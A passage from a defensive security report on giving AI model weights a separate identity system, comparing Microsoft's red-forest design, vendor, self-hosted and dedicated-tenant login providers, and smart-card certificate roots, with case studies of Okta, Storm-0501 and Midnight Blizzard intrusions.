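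The gateway also should not hold any secret that can replace one of the logins. CISA cites a report by the security firm Volexity that the SolarWinds intruders used a stolen secret key to bypass a second login factor on a webmail server. The second factor was a separate product, but anyone with the key could fake the proof that a user had passed it.

Adding a second login system reduces availability, because researchers are locked out whenever either system is down. Suppose the corporate login works 99.9 percent of the time and the second, run by a smaller team, works 99.5 percent of the time. The first is then down for about 9 hours a year and the second for about 44. If the outages are independent, researchers lose access for about 53 hours a year. An attacker who only wants to disrupt the company's research can also do so by taking down either system.

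The worst outage would probably follow a corporate breach. If the company has only one identity system and has to rebuild it, as CISA advised many SolarWinds victims to do, nobody can use the weights until the rebuild is far enough along. With a second system, research could in principle continue on that system alone, provided the company was confident the intruder had not reached it.

A lockout of several weeks would be very expensive for a laboratory that trains models around the clock, so the laboratory will want an emergency procedure that admits people with only one login. But an intruder who controls the second system could disable the corporate login and wait for the laboratory to use the procedure. A safer version would admit only a few named people, in person, with keys the laboratory had already set aside, and would end automatically after a few hours. That would keep urgent work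 going, but most researchers would still have to wait.

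## Why did Microsoft retire the red forest but keep a similar design for itself?

Large organisations have already tried giving their most sensitive accounts a separate identity system. For about ten years, Microsoft's model for this was the Enhanced Security Admin Environment (ESAE), or "red forest", which moves the most powerful IT administrators' accounts into a separate Active Directory forest. Microsoft's *Enhanced Security Admin Environment* now describes ESAE as a legacy approach and no longer recommends it to most customers, but says Microsoft still runs a similar architecture itself.

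### How stolen logins spread through a forest

When an administrator signs in to a Windows machine, the machine may keep proof of her identity in memory so that she doesn't have to retype her password for every server she contacts. This proof may be a hash, a scrambled form of the password that some Windows logins accept in its place, or a ticket, Active Directory's counterpart of a token. An intruder who controls the machine can copy the hash or ticket and use it elsewhere. Microsoft's *Securing Privileged Access* names these attacks, pass-the-hash and pass-the-ticket, as ways for intruders to quickly reach the systems they want.

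An intruder who had infected one employee's laptop could break something on it and wait for IT to help. If a domain administrator logged in to fix the fault, the intruder could take over that administrator's domain, a subdivision of the forest. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security warns that intruders can cross between domains, so a compromise anywhere in a forest can spread to all of it.

One defence is to restrict where administrators log in. Microsoft's *Tier model for partitioning administrative privileges* sorts them into three tiers by what they control:

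- Tier 0 administrators control the directory, including the domain controllers, which are the servers that hold it and check logins.
- Tier 1 administrators control the company's servers and applications.
- Tier 2 administrators control employees' workstations.

A tier 0 account may not log in to an ordinary server or a workstation, and a tier 1 account may not log in to a workstation. Someone who manages both domain controllers and ordinary servers gets two accounts. The intruder on the infected laptop can then steal only a workstation administrator's login, which gives access to other workstations but not to the directory.

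With tiers alone, though, the tier 0 accounts are still in the production forest with everyone else's. One mistake among that forest's thousands of permissions could let a lower-tier account reset a tier 0 password. ESAE moves the administrators' accounts out of the production forest.

### One administrator's login

Suppose an administrator has to repair a production domain controller. She signs in at a privileged access workstation, a locked-down computer that belongs to the admin forest and is used only for administration. One of the admin forest's own domain controllers checks her credentials and issues a ticket. According to Microsoft's *Implement ESAE forests*, the admin forest should have a single domain, run no applications and block internet connections in both directions, which leaves an intruder few ways in.

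Her workstation then requests access to the production server. The company has set up a one-way trust, so the production forest accepts identities verified by the admin forest, but the admin forest doesn't accept production accounts. An intruder who controls the production directory therefore can't create an account that works in the admin forest, and the corporate help desk can't reset her password.

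The production forest also applies selective authentication, which lets accounts from the admin forest log in only to machines where they have permission. Her account might work on the domain controllers and a few management servers, but not on a salesman's laptop. Finally, the server checks her group memberships and gives her full control because she is an administrator of the production forest.

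An intruder who already controls that server may capture her login while she uses it and abuse it in production. He gains much less in the admin forest, where her account has no administrative rights.

Under ESAE, everyone except administrators still logs in through the production forest. If researchers used production accounts to reach the weights, an intruder who took over that forest would get the weights without touching the admin forest. A company that only built a red forest would therefore harden its corporate login without giving the weights a separate identity system.

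### The clean source principle

Microsoft justifies the design with the clean source principle, which requires everything a system's security depends on to be at least as trustworthy as the system itself. Microsoft's *Success criteria for privileged access strategy* counts anyone or anything that controls a system as such a dependency, because an attacker who takes over the controller can take over the system.

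The principle applies to each dependency in the chain. A domain controller often runs as a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside a real one, and whoever manages the real machine can take over the simulated one. Microsoft therefore wants the admin forest's domain controllers to run on secure hosts. It also tells companies to check downloaded installation files against the vendor's published fingerprints, since a tampered file would compromise every server built from it.

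The principle also determines how to set up one laptop for both an administrator's office work and administration, if the company can't afford two. Microsoft (2017) advised running the admin system directly on the laptop and the everyday desktop as a virtual machine inside it. If the setup were reversed, a malicious email attachment that took over the everyday desktop could also take over the admin system running on top of it.

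For model weights, the principle covers indirect control paths, which are chains of permissions or tools that let one account take over another account or machine. For example, the weights may depend on a gateway, which depends on a second identity provider, which depends on its administrator's laptop. If corporate IT installs the laptop's software, the weights are no safer than corporate IT, however strong the gateway and the provider are.

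Few companies satisfy the clean source principle throughout their systems. *The Clean Source Principle and the Future of Identity Security* (2025), from the security firm SpecterOps, finds that modern companies violate it constantly because their identity systems have so many connections. Microsoft says that most enterprises have many thousands of control relationships, some of them circular, and that its own strategy is to untangle the most important ones first.

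As an exception, Microsoft lets staff use personal devices for ordinary company work, but not for privileged work. Some vendors claim that their access-management products make it safe to reach sensitive systems from a less secure device. Microsoft disagrees, based on the incidents it has investigated. If it is right, a gateway in front of the weights can't make up for an insecure laptop, and the second identity system needs its own computers.

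### Flaws in the boundary between forests

ESAE relies on Microsoft's long-standing claim that the forest is a security boundary, meaning that no outside administrator can take control of a forest unless its own administrators allow it. *Not A Security Boundary* (Will Schroeder, SpecterOps, 2018) showed that this claim was false under default settings for two forests that trusted each other.

An intruder who controlled a certain kind of server in one forest could make a domain controller in the other forest connect to it. The domain controller sent a ticket that let the server act in its name, and the intruder could use that ticket to take full control of the second forest. Every ordinary domain controller was this kind of server by default, and a forgotten test machine might be one too. Schroeder imagined a large company that buys a start-up, links the two forests and loses control of its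 own because the start-up had left one test server running.

Each step used a feature that worked as Microsoft designed it. Schroeder reported the problem on 23 October 2018, and a week later Microsoft told him it would not issue a security update but might change the behaviour in a future version of Windows.

Microsoft fixed this in 2019. Since 2012, Windows Server had included a setting to block such tickets from crossing between forests, but it let them through by default, which Microsoft's *Updates to TGT delegation across incoming trusts in Windows Server* now calls unsafe. In March 2019, Microsoft added the setting to older versions of Windows Server. It made blocking the default for new trusts in May and for existing ones in July, eight and a half months after Schroeder's report. Companies can still allow the tickets if an old application needs them.

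The blog post *Active Directory forest trusts part 2* describes a separate flaw, which its author reported in October 2019 and Microsoft patched in February 2020. A forest that trusts another keeps a list of identifiers it will accept from that forest, and updates the list daily by querying the trusted forest. An intruder who controlled the trusted forest could add an identifier belonging to one of the trusting forest's servers and, after the next update, gain administrator access to that server.

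These flaws did less damage to the red forest than to most other arrangements. Schroeder could not get his attack to work in either direction across a one-way trust, the kind ESAE uses. He thought an intruder might still capture a ticket if a privileged account from the admin forest connected to a compromised production server. He also pointed out that Microsoft's planning advice allowed for applications that need a two-way trust, and a company with such a trust would have exposed its admin forest.

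The flaw patched in 2020 let an intruder move from a trusted forest into a forest that trusted it. In a red forest design, production trusts the admin forest, so the flaw let an intruder move from the admin forest into production, where the administrators already have full control. But a weight environment that accepted corporate logins through a forest trust would trust the less secure side, and a corporate intruder could have used the flaw to get into its servers.

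Since these fixes, the boundary seems to hold by default. SpecterOps' *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2025) explains that BloodHound, a tool that maps possible attack routes, treats a trust inside one forest as a route an attacker can follow, but a trust between two forests as one he can't follow automatically. The abstract of the TROOPERS talk *Breaking Boundaries* warns that misconfigurations and delegated permissions can still open a way across.

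A weight environment can avoid most of this by having no trust with the corporate forest. ESAE needs a trust because its administrators work in production, whereas researchers can work on the weights inside the weight environment. *Active Directory forest trusts part 2* lists three ways an intruder might still cross a fully patched trust: permissions one forest has granted to the other's users, passwords people use in both, and further flaws in how Windows handles trusts. Of the three, only reused passwords still apply when there is no trust.

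### What replaced the red forest

Microsoft's main stated reason for retiring ESAE is its narrow scope. Microsoft designed ESAE when companies ran Active Directory on their own servers, and it protects only the administrators of those servers. It does not cover a Global Administrator in Entra ID, who controls a company's cloud tenant, or a business user who handles sensitive data. Microsoft also says that its cloud-based replacement is less complex and quicker to deploy, and that it needs less capital. Microsoft does not give the flaws in forest trusts as a reason.

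The replacement has two parts, a general model of access and a plan for putting it into practice. The enterprise access model turns the three tiers into planes and access routes, as Microsoft's *Enterprise access model* sets out:

| Old tier | Place in the new model | What belongs there |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 0 | Control plane | Identity systems and anything else that decides who gets access |
| Tier 1 | Management plane | Tools for running IT across the whole company |
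| Tier 1 | Data and workload plane | Applications, data and the administration of each one |
| Tier 2 | User access and application access | The routes by which people and programs reach everything else |

Microsoft's newer version, *Design an enterprise access architecture*, adds AI agents to the access routes, whether they act for a user or on their own.

The rapid modernization plan (RaMP) is the practical part, and Microsoft's *Securing privileged access* describes it as a way to make the most effective quick improvements. It keeps separate accounts for administration, as ESAE did, but it requires Entra ID, according to ADMIN Magazine. Policies in the cloud service check the administrator's account and device before granting access. Microsoft's *Establish a privileged access strategy* calls the result a "closed loop" because only trustworthy devices, accounts and intermediate systems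 can take part.

In this model, an AI company's weights would belong in the data and workload plane, where Microsoft places "models, and intellectual property". Microsoft warns that an intruder who compromises the control plane can often indirectly control all the other planes. A company that followed the model in the usual way would therefore protect the weights by making its central identity system very secure. Under the clean source principle, that system would have to be as secure as the weights require, while also handling every employee's email login. The model allows more than one central identity system but includes no rule for when to build a second.

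### The design that Microsoft kept

Microsoft still accepts ESAE in exceptional cases, typically isolated sites without access to cloud services, such as critical infrastructure. It says a company that already runs a red forest as intended has "no urgency to retire or replace" it, but warns that the added complexity and operating cost create extra risk. It does not tell isolated organisations without a red forest to build one, and instead recommends that they harden the Active Directory they already run.

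Microsoft then notes that it runs a similar architecture internally because of the "extreme security requirements" of providing cloud services to organisations around the world. It gives no details there, but has published an account of how its corporate IT organisation protects administrators. That account may describe a different system, although the two have a lot in common.

Microsoft's design centres on what it calls a high-risk environment, a private cloud in a secure datacentre that does not depend on outside systems, teams or services. Administrators have identities separate from their corporate ones, with a different identity for each service they run, so a stolen account gives access to one service at most. Microsoft found that systems built in the older production environment were hard to separate from the tools and services already there, and that each remaining dependency raised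 the risk.

Administrators can enter the environment only from a secure admin workstation. Microsoft has these laptops made on a dedicated manufacturing line and tracks each one from the factory to its user. Office work happens in a separate virtual machine on the same laptop. Microsoft's *Protecting high risk environments with secure admin workstations* emphasizes leaving software off the admin side, since an email program that isn't installed can't deliver a phishing link. According to Microsoft's *Protecting high-value assets with secure admin workstations*, an employee who needs a workstation for a high-value system must first get approval from the system's owner, who then asks the workstation team to make one.

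The workstation doesn't give its user any rights over the systems she manages. She has to request them, and they normally last between four and eight hours. A thief with her smart card and PIN would still have to get through the request process. Every three months, the employee, her manager and the owner of the role must all confirm that she still needs the role.

The team that runs this system supports more than 40,000 administrators. The system's security therefore comes from separate identities, controlled devices and short-lived rights, not from keeping the number of privileged users very small, which a weight environment could do.

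Microsoft's design also still relies on a policy in its cloud identity service to enforce the rule that administrators need a secure workstation to use their privileges. Another company that copied this would depend on Microsoft for that rule.

### Which reasons apply to model weights?

The lack of cloud coverage is a good reason not to use an on-premises Active Directory forest for weights stored in a cloud. But a company could build a second identity system in a separate cloud tenant, so this is only a weak argument against such systems in general.

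Microsoft's complaint that ESAE protects too few people applies less to model weights. An ordinary company spreads its valuable data across many systems and users, so protecting a few administrators leaves most of it exposed. A weight environment has so few users that the company can list them all. The company would have to put researchers as well as administrators in the separate identity system, which the original ESAE design does not do.

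The warning about complexity applies fully to an AI company. A poorly maintained red forest is the badly run second system described in the worked example. Microsoft can spread the cost of a round-the-clock support team over 40,000 administrators, but an AI company would need much of the same support for a few hundred people at most.

The argument for quick wins applies or not depending on which security improvements a company has already made. Microsoft considers a rigorous supply chain review appropriate for organisations facing highly sophisticated attackers, but still ranks it below its other controls. An AI company whose administrators still read email on the machines they use for administration should fix that first.

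Researchers also work differently from the administrators for whom Microsoft built its workstations. Engineers review and sign every script before anyone can run it on those machines. An administrator who uses the same tools every week can work this way, but a researcher may write new code several times a day. Microsoft's *Use privileged access workstations* warns that people tend to abandon secure tools that slow them down. One compromise would be to lock down the researcher's laptop and tightly limit what can leave the weight environment, but let her run new code inside it. The SL5 draft is stricter and bans interactive coding.

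Microsoft's stated reason for keeping its own version probably applies to frontier weights too. An intruder with the right administrator's login at a cloud provider could harm many customers at once, and a company can't take back stolen weights. In both cases, one break-in can do enough damage to justify a design that would be wasteful elsewhere. Still, Microsoft's choice shows that it considers the design worth the money, which is weaker evidence than a record of attacks the design stopped. Microsoft also has a motive that an AI company lacks. It runs the cloud identity service its customers depend on, so its engineers presumably need a way in that works when that service is broken or compromised.

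An AI company starting today would not need to build all of ESAE. It could give the weight environment its own directory, with no trust in the corporate one and a handful of administrators who work only from dedicated machines. That directory would already be much like a red forest, with few accounts and no email, but it would also contain the researchers and control access to the weights. Adding a red forest would mean running a third directory to protect only that handful of administrators.

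## Who should host the second identity provider?

Whoever controls the servers that run the separate identity directory can usually decide who can access the weights. A company can rent a login service from a specialist vendor such as Okta, run identity software on its own machines, or open a second tenant at the cloud provider that already runs its corporate login.

| | Vendor's service | Self-run software | Dedicated tenant |
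|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the signing keys | The vendor | The company, ideally in its own tamper-resistant hardware | The cloud provider |
| Who can reset an administrator's login | Another of the company's administrators, and any vendor staff whose tools allow it | Another administrator, or anyone who controls the server | Another administrator of that tenant, and any provider staff whose tools allow it |
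| Who patches it | The vendor | The company, once its supplier releases a fix | The cloud provider |
| What happens when it is offline | Researchers wait for the vendor | The company repairs it | Researchers wait for the cloud provider |

### Renting a login service

A specialist vendor can employ more identity engineers than an AI company can. If the corporate login runs on Microsoft's cloud, a vendor such as Okta also uses different code and signing keys, so one flaw is less likely to open both systems. But the vendor's support staff, their contractors and the systems they use become part of the identity plane. Intruders exploited Okta's support operations in 2022 and 2023.

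In January 2022, an intruder took over the workstation of a support engineer at Sitel, an Okta contractor. Okta did not know at first which customers the intruder had reached, so it counted every customer whose tenant any Sitel engineer had opened over five days. After reviewing more than 125,000 log entries, Okta (2022) put the maximum at 366 customers, or about 2.5 percent of its customers.

The final count was two breached customers. The intruder controlled the workstation for only 25 minutes, according to The Record's *Okta says two customers breached during January security incident*, and was unable to change settings or reset anyone's password or second factor, according to Anvilogic's *Okta Completes Investigation of January 2022 Breach*. Okta's restrictions on its support engineers, who could not create or delete users, for example, helped contain the damage.

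From 28 September to 17 October 2023, an intruder had access to files in Okta's customer support system. *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System*, by Okta's security chief (Bradbury, 2023), linked the files to 134 customers, less than 1 percent of the total, but this first count was too low. Some of the files were recordings of browser traffic, which customers send so that support staff can diagnose a fault. The recordings contained session tokens, which prove to a website that a browser has already logged in, so a thief who copies one may not need the password or the hardware key. Krebs on Security (2023) reported that the intruder could use these tokens to add or change authorised users in a customer's account.

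On 29 November, Okta disclosed that the breach had affected nearly all of its more than 18,000 customers. The intruder had also downloaded a report listing every support system user's name and email address, according to Okta's *October Customer Support Security Incident*. Okta's investigators had recreated the report earlier, but their file was smaller because they had applied filters and the intruder had not, according to Cyber Security Hub's *IOTW: Okta data breach affects all customer support users*.

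The two 2023 figures measure different things. For 99.6 percent of the people in the report, the only contact details were a name and an email address, which aren't enough to log in. The list would still help an attacker choose whom to deceive, because the people who write to an identity vendor's support desk are often identity administrators.

In both years, customers relied on the vendor to tell them whether they were affected, and its first answer was wrong by a wide margin. The Record's *Okta security breach affected all customer support system users* reports that BeyondTrust, a security firm and Okta customer, warned Okta of a possible incident in early October 2023. Okta told its customers on 19 October. In the meantime, an AI company that used an Okta login to protect its weights would have had to decide, with very little information, whether to lock out its researchers.

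A more recent case is still in dispute. In October 2026, a group leaked data on more than 40,000 employees of the US Department of Homeland Security and claimed to have obtained it through Okta's sign-on service, according to Mint's *$38.4 bn market cap: DHS Data leak details*. Okta said it had no evidence of a compromise. Both accounts could be true, because a thief with one employee's login can get data through Okta's service without breaching Okta itself.

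Okta runs separate environments for certain US government and military customers, with their own support system. The intruder in the 2023 breach did not reach that system, SecurityWeek reported. An AI company could ask its vendor for the same arrangement. It could also forbid its administrators to send browser recordings to support, or require them to remove the tokens first.

A rented service normally has a sign-in page on the internet, which attackers can imitate. In a phone-phishing campaign active since March 2026, callers posed as support staff and sent employees to fake login pages, most of which mimicked Okta's. The fake pages could not defeat phishing-resistant logins such as hardware keys, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Inception Extortion Brand Tied to SSO Vishing Campaign*. The need for an internet connection is a harder problem to solve, because it rules out a rented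 service for weights on a fully isolated network.

### Running the software in-house

If the company runs the identity provider itself, no outside support staff can access it and the signing key never has to leave the building. The provider can also work without the internet. But the company's own staff have to notice each new flaw in the software and fix it before an attacker exploits it.

They may have no time at all. In 2025, attackers exploited a flaw in Oracle Identity Manager, software that companies use to create and change employees' accounts, though not to check their logins. One part of the program did not check who was sending it requests. *Oracle Fusion Middleware Vulnerability*, an advisory from California's cybersecurity centre, Cal-CSIC, explains that an attacker who could reach the program over the network could therefore take it over without logging in, and then freely create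 or modify accounts.

The flaw is number CVE-2025-61757 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The order of events was unfavourable to the people running the software:

| Date (2025) | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 August to 9 September | Decoy servers record attempts to reach the vulnerable component |
| 21 October | The catalogue entry appears; Oracle's fix comes in its October update |
| 20 November | The researchers who found the flaw publish technical details |
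| 21 November | CISA adds it to its list of flaws that attackers are exploiting |
| 12 December | Deadline for US federal agencies to patch |

The dates for the decoy servers come from SOCRadar. The dates for the catalogue entry and the deadline come from OffSeq's *CISA Warns of Actively Exploited Critical Oracle Identity Manager Zero-Day Vulnerability* (2025), and the November dates come from Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Patch of Actively Exploited Flaw in Oracle Identity Manager*.

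An operator who installed the fix on 21 October was a month ahead of the published details but more than seven weeks behind the first recorded attempts, while one who waited for CISA's warning had no lead over attackers. The extent of the attacks was unknown, according to heise online's *Patch now! Malicious code attacks on Oracle Identity Manager observed*. The first recorded attempts were against a decoy, so they do not prove that anyone broke into a real company before October, but CISA confirmed that attackers had exploited the flaw by November.

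Keycloak, an open-source identity provider that many organisations run themselves, is closer to what an AI company would install. The Hacker News' *Critical Keycloak Password Reset Flaw* (2026) reported that in August 2026 its developers fixed a flaw that let someone with no login reset any user's password without clicking the link in the confirmation email. Intruder's *CVE-2026-18963* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 9.1 out of 10. It was one of 20 flaws that Keycloak fixed in two weeks, four of which allowed account takeover. Expert Insights' *Keycloak Fixed 20 CVEs in Two Weeks, Four Allowing Account Takeover*, which gives those figures, found no reports of attackers using the flaws at that time. The number of fixes may partly reflect careful searching by Keycloak's maintainers, but it is still a lot for a team of three or four identity engineers to test and install.

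Two other Keycloak flaws matter more for separation, because they could affect a company that sets up its second provider to accept corporate logins and later disables that connection. GCVE (2026), a public database of vulnerabilities, records both. In one, Keycloak kept accepting statements signed with the disabled provider's key. In the other, someone could sign in through a disabled provider by reusing an old login request. An administrator would have seen the corporate connection marked as disabled while a corporate intruder could still use it. Deleting the connection would probably have been safer than disabling it, and never creating it would probably have been safer than either.

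The company can make such flaws much harder to exploit by placing the identity provider where few people can reach it. The attacker in the Oracle case needed a network connection to the software. If the provider accepts connections only from machines inside the weight environment, a stranger on the internet can't connect to it, though an intruder on a researcher's machine can. A provider that serves one or two hundred people can also omit optional features. For example, it doesn't need a forgotten-password page if people use hardware keys and resets are done in person.

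Isolation also slows patching, because somebody has to bring each update in from outside, check it and install it, perhaps during a maintenance window agreed with the training team. A delay of a few weeks may be acceptable when only a hundred vetted people can reach the software, but it would not be for a provider with a public sign-in page. A company that chooses to run the software itself should therefore also restrict network access to it.

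The clean source principle applies to the hardware too. If the provider runs as a virtual machine on the corporate IT department's servers, the company does all the work of self-hosting without getting the separation.

### A dedicated tenant with cloud-only administrators

A second tenant is quick to create, and the cloud provider patches it. By default, an administrator of the corporate tenant has no rights in the new one. Whether it stays separate depends on where its accounts come from.

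A cloud-only account is created directly in the tenant instead of being synchronised from the company's own Active Directory. Changes to an Active Directory account can carry over to its synchronised copy, so Microsoft advises never giving the copy more rights in the cloud than an ordinary user has, either directly or through a nested group. It also recommends that administrators have cloud-only accounts, sign in with more than a password and use computers that the cloud service manages.

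This advice protects the tenant's administrators, but in a tenant that controls access to weights, the researchers need cloud-only accounts too. Microsoft also recommends creating ordinary accounts automatically from a cloud-based personnel system, so that an intruder in the local directory can't create accounts for fake employees, but an intruder in the personnel system still could. The weight environment has so few users that its staff can instead create each account by hand after meeting the person.

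Guest accounts are an easy mistake to make because they spare researchers a second login. Entra ID lets a tenant invite a user from another tenant, who then signs in with her existing login. This is a form of federation, because the corporate tenant still authenticates the researcher. Microsoft's *Best practices for all isolation architectures* warns that Entra ID cannot itself verify a guest's identity and that guests may join with a single login factor.

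Microsoft's standard for isolation is looser than model weights require. Microsoft tells companies to avoid old-style Active Directory trusts between an isolated tenant and other environments, but allows modern federation instead. That is a sensible compromise for many purposes, but with model weights it would let an attacker use a forged corporate token to enter the isolated tenant.

Some of Microsoft's other advice also applies to model weights. It suggests letting staff register a hardware key only at a physical location where someone can verify their identity. It also suggests giving the isolated tenant its own visual design, so that administrators don't change settings in the wrong tenant by mistake. And it warns that someone with owner's rights over a subscription, the account that holds a customer's cloud machines and storage, may be able to move it to a different tenant. If that subscription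 held the weights, its owner could put them under another identity system without changing anything in the one that protects them.

Microsoft's proposal for reducing the risk from insiders is more doubtful. A company could hand its most powerful administrator roles to an outside service firm and have the company's own staff approve each use, so that no employee could act alone. But attackers could then get in through the outside firm's laptops and support staff, much as they got into Okta through Sitel's, and an AI company would know less about the firm's staff than about its own employees.

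The tenant also needs emergency accounts in case every ordinary administrator is locked out. Microsoft recommends at least two cloud-only accounts, with hardware keys kept in separate fireproof safes and a test every 90 days. The company should exempt these accounts from its sign-in rules, since a faulty rule may have caused the lockout. That leaves the tenant's most powerful accounts with the fewest automatic checks, so the company has to rely on the safes and on alerts for every use to protect them. The accounts can fix a lockout that the company caused, but they won't work if the cloud provider's login service is down.

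### How a synchronised account carried an intruder into the cloud

In August 2025, Microsoft described an attack by Storm-0501, a criminal group that steals or destroys data for ransom. The victim was a large company with several subsidiaries, which had separate cloud tenants and Active Directory domains. But trusts connected the domains, and several servers copied accounts from the domains into the tenants.

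Microsoft's description of the attack begins after the intruders had taken control of one domain. They used the server that copied accounts into the first tenant to study that tenant's users, then tried to sign in as several privileged users. They seem to have had valid passwords, but the sign-ins failed because the tenant required a second factor.

The intruders then moved across the domain trusts to another subsidiary and took over the server that synchronised accounts to a second cloud tenant. There they found a synchronised account with the Global Administrator role, which belonged to a program or service. They changed its password in the local directory, the synchronisation service copied the new password to the cloud, and they signed in. Nobody had registered a second factor for the account, so the login page prompted them to register their own.

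The tenant's one remaining defence was to accept administrator sign-ins only from certain company machines, so the intruders went from machine to machine until they found one that qualified. That gave them control of the tenant. They added a trusted issuer of their own, gave themselves ownership of the company's cloud storage, copied its data out and deleted as much as they could, including backups. They sent the ransom demand over Microsoft Teams from an employee's account.

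For model weights, the damage would have been done at the copying stage, and no backup would have helped.

The case supports two separate measures that Microsoft recommends: cloud-only administrator accounts and hardware keys. If that administrator account had been cloud-only, changing a password in the local directory would not have given the intruders access to it. If it had already had a hardware key, the new password would not have been enough, as the failed attempts on the first tenant suggest. The device check only delayed the intruders, because the machines it accepted belonged to the corporate network they had already broken into. A weight environment that registers its own laptops would not have that weakness.

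The worked example put the chance of an intruder crossing between systems at 20 percent. The chance was probably far higher in this attack because the company's tenants, though separate, had trusted domains and copied accounts, and a determined intruder needed only one neglected account to cross.

### How a test tenant led into the corporate one

Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard* (2024) describes an intrusion into Microsoft itself, in which the attackers moved from a small, unimportant tenant into a large one. Midnight Blizzard is Microsoft's name for a group that the US and UK governments identify as Russia's foreign intelligence service, which the US also blamed for the SolarWinds intrusions.

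The group tried common passwords on a limited number of accounts, slowly enough to avoid setting off alarms, and sent the attempts through home internet connections to make them look like ordinary traffic. One password worked on an account in an old test tenant that did not require a second factor.

The test tenant held nothing of great value, but it contained a forgotten test application with extensive rights in Microsoft's corporate environment. Applications can have their own permissions and use them without anyone signing in. The intruders took over the application, created more applications, and made a new corporate user to approve them. They then used the test application's rights to let the new applications read corporate mailboxes, including some belonging to senior leaders. The access began in November 2023, according to TechTarget's *Microsoft: Legacy account hacked by Russian APT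 had no MFA*, and Microsoft detected it on 12 January 2024.

A company could have followed all the advice on cloud-only administrators and still missed the link between the two tenants, because it was neither a shared account nor a synchronised password. An AI company is likely to create such links. Someone may want a corporate dashboard to show how many processors a training run is using, or a corporate tool to collect evaluation results, and the simplest way to do either is to give an application rights in both tenants. An intruder can then use that application to cross between them without a hardware key. The safest rule is that no application has rights in both tenants, and that data leaves the weight environment only when something inside sends it.

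Microsoft says that its current policies would require a second factor if it set up the same tenant today. Those policies would not remove an existing tenant that everyone has forgotten, which is a drawback of running several identity systems over many years. A company that tests a second identity provider in a pilot tenant should delete the pilot once the production tenant works.

### Two tenants at one provider share its code and keys

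Separate tenants have separate users and administrators, but the provider runs the same software for both and controls the keys that sign their tokens. The customer can't change that through any setting. An attacker who steals one key can therefore access both tenants if the provider's checks fail, as they did when intruders used a commercial key to read government email.

*One Token to rule them all*, by the security researcher Mollema, describes a flaw (CVE-2025-55241) that could have let him take over nearly every Entra ID tenant in the world. He found it in July 2025 and Microsoft has patched it, according to iTnews' *Actor auth tokens gave Global Admin access across Azure Entra ID tenants*.

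In the earlier worked example, the yearly chance of a loss was 1.1 percent when the gateway required both logins. Suppose both logins come from tenants at one provider, and an attacker has a 0.5 percent chance each year of gaining control of that provider's whole identity service. (This number is invented, like the others.) The total rises to about 1.6 percent. If the company then closes every route between its tenants, the part of the risk it can influence falls to 0.1 percent, but the total is still 0.6 percent. The shared provider then accounts for more than four-fifths of the risk, up from about a third.

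A company with many open routes between its systems should close those first, and a second tenant at the same provider is a reasonable start. Once it has closed them, it gains more by moving one of the logins to a different vendor or to its own servers.

The choice of host also depends on where the weights are. If they are in the same provider's datacentres, an attacker who controls the provider may be able to read them from storage or memory without logging in. A login from another vendor would then add little protection against that attacker, unless encryption keeps the weights unreadable to the provider. If the weights are on the company's own hardware, a cloud login gives the provider a new way in. So the login should normally run somewhere the company already has to trust with the weights.

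If the weights are on an isolated network, the second identity provider should be software the company runs itself inside that network. If they are in a public cloud, a dedicated tenant with cloud-only accounts adds the fewest new organisations that could let someone in. A specialist vendor is the best choice when the company is mainly worried about a flaw in the corporate provider's login service and lacks the staff to run its own provider.

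The table compares the three choices, assuming that everyone signs in with a hardware key, the gateway accepts only the new provider, and no account, application or laptop links that provider to the corporate side.

| Attacker | Vendor's service | Self-run software | Dedicated tenant at the corporate provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder who controls the corporate directory | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
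| Caller who lures a researcher to a fake login page | Stopped by the hardware key | Stopped by the hardware key | Stopped by the hardware key |
| Intruder in the host's customer support system | Not reliably stopped | Stopped, as no outside support staff have access | Not reliably stopped |
| Attacker using a newly published flaw in the login software | Usually stopped, if the vendor patches first | Stopped if the company patches in time or the attacker can't reach the server | Usually stopped, if the provider patches first |
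| Attacker using a flaw in the login software that nobody else knows | Not reliably stopped | Stopped only if the attacker can't reach the server | Not reliably stopped |
| Attacker who controls the corporate cloud provider | Stopped if neither the vendor nor the weights depend on that provider | Stopped if the server and the weights are elsewhere | Not stopped |
| Dishonest administrator of the new provider | Not stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped |

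## Can an organisation's own certificates and smart cards be an independent root?

Login services usually identify users with signed tokens, so anyone who controls a service's signing key can impersonate any of its users. A company can avoid this by giving each researcher a smart card, a card or USB device whose chip holds a private key, and having the gateway check the card directly. The company then needs its own certificate authority (CA), which signs certificates that bind a key to a person or machine. The CA's key becomes the trust root, and it is independent only if corporate IT can't control it.

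### How a card login works

The company first creates a root CA, which only certifies other CAs. It keeps the root offline so that nobody can attack it over a network. The root certifies an issuing CA, which issues the certificates on the cards. If a thief steals the issuing CA's key, the company can use the root to revoke that CA's certificate and certify a new CA.

Next, the researcher's card generates a key pair. The private key stays on the chip. The issuing CA signs a certificate containing her name and public key.

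To sign in, she inserts the card and types a PIN. Her laptop sends the certificate to the gateway, and the card signs a summary of the connection. The summary includes a random number the gateway has just chosen, which stops a thief from replaying an old login. The gateway verifies the card's signature with the public key in the certificate, then verifies the issuing CA's signature on that certificate and the root's signature on the issuing CA's own certificate.

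Up to this point, corporate IT can affect the result only if it manages her laptop. But the gateway still has to check whether the company has revoked her certificate and which account the certificate gives access to.

To check whether a certificate has been revoked, the gateway can download a list signed by the CA or query a server, called a responder, about each certificate. An intruder who controls the website that hosts the list can't alter it without invalidating the signature, but he can keep serving an old copy, so a stolen card works until that copy expires. An intruder who controls the responder can approve any revoked card. Either way, he still needs a card and its PIN, which limits the weakness.

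Matching the certificate to an account is more dangerous. If the gateway looks up the account in the corporate directory, a corporate administrator can link the researcher's account to somebody else's card, and every signature would still be genuine.

Active Directory also stores the list of CAs whose certificates it accepts for login. Two SpecterOps researchers, harmj0y and tifkin_ (2021), call this list "the root of domain-based certificate auth" in slides for the Black Hat security conference. An intruder with enough control of the directory can add his own CA to it and issue himself a certificate in anyone's name, much as the SolarWinds intruders added trusted issuers.

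The weight environment can avoid both problems by keeping its own table of accepted certificates and the accounts they open. For one or two hundred people, the table is short. If it lists exact certificates and not just names, a fraudulent certificate from the trusted CA does not work until somebody adds it, and deleting a row ends a card's access at once. Access then depends more on the table than on the CA, so the people who can edit the table need at least as much scrutiny as the CA's staff.

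### Creating the root and issuing the cards

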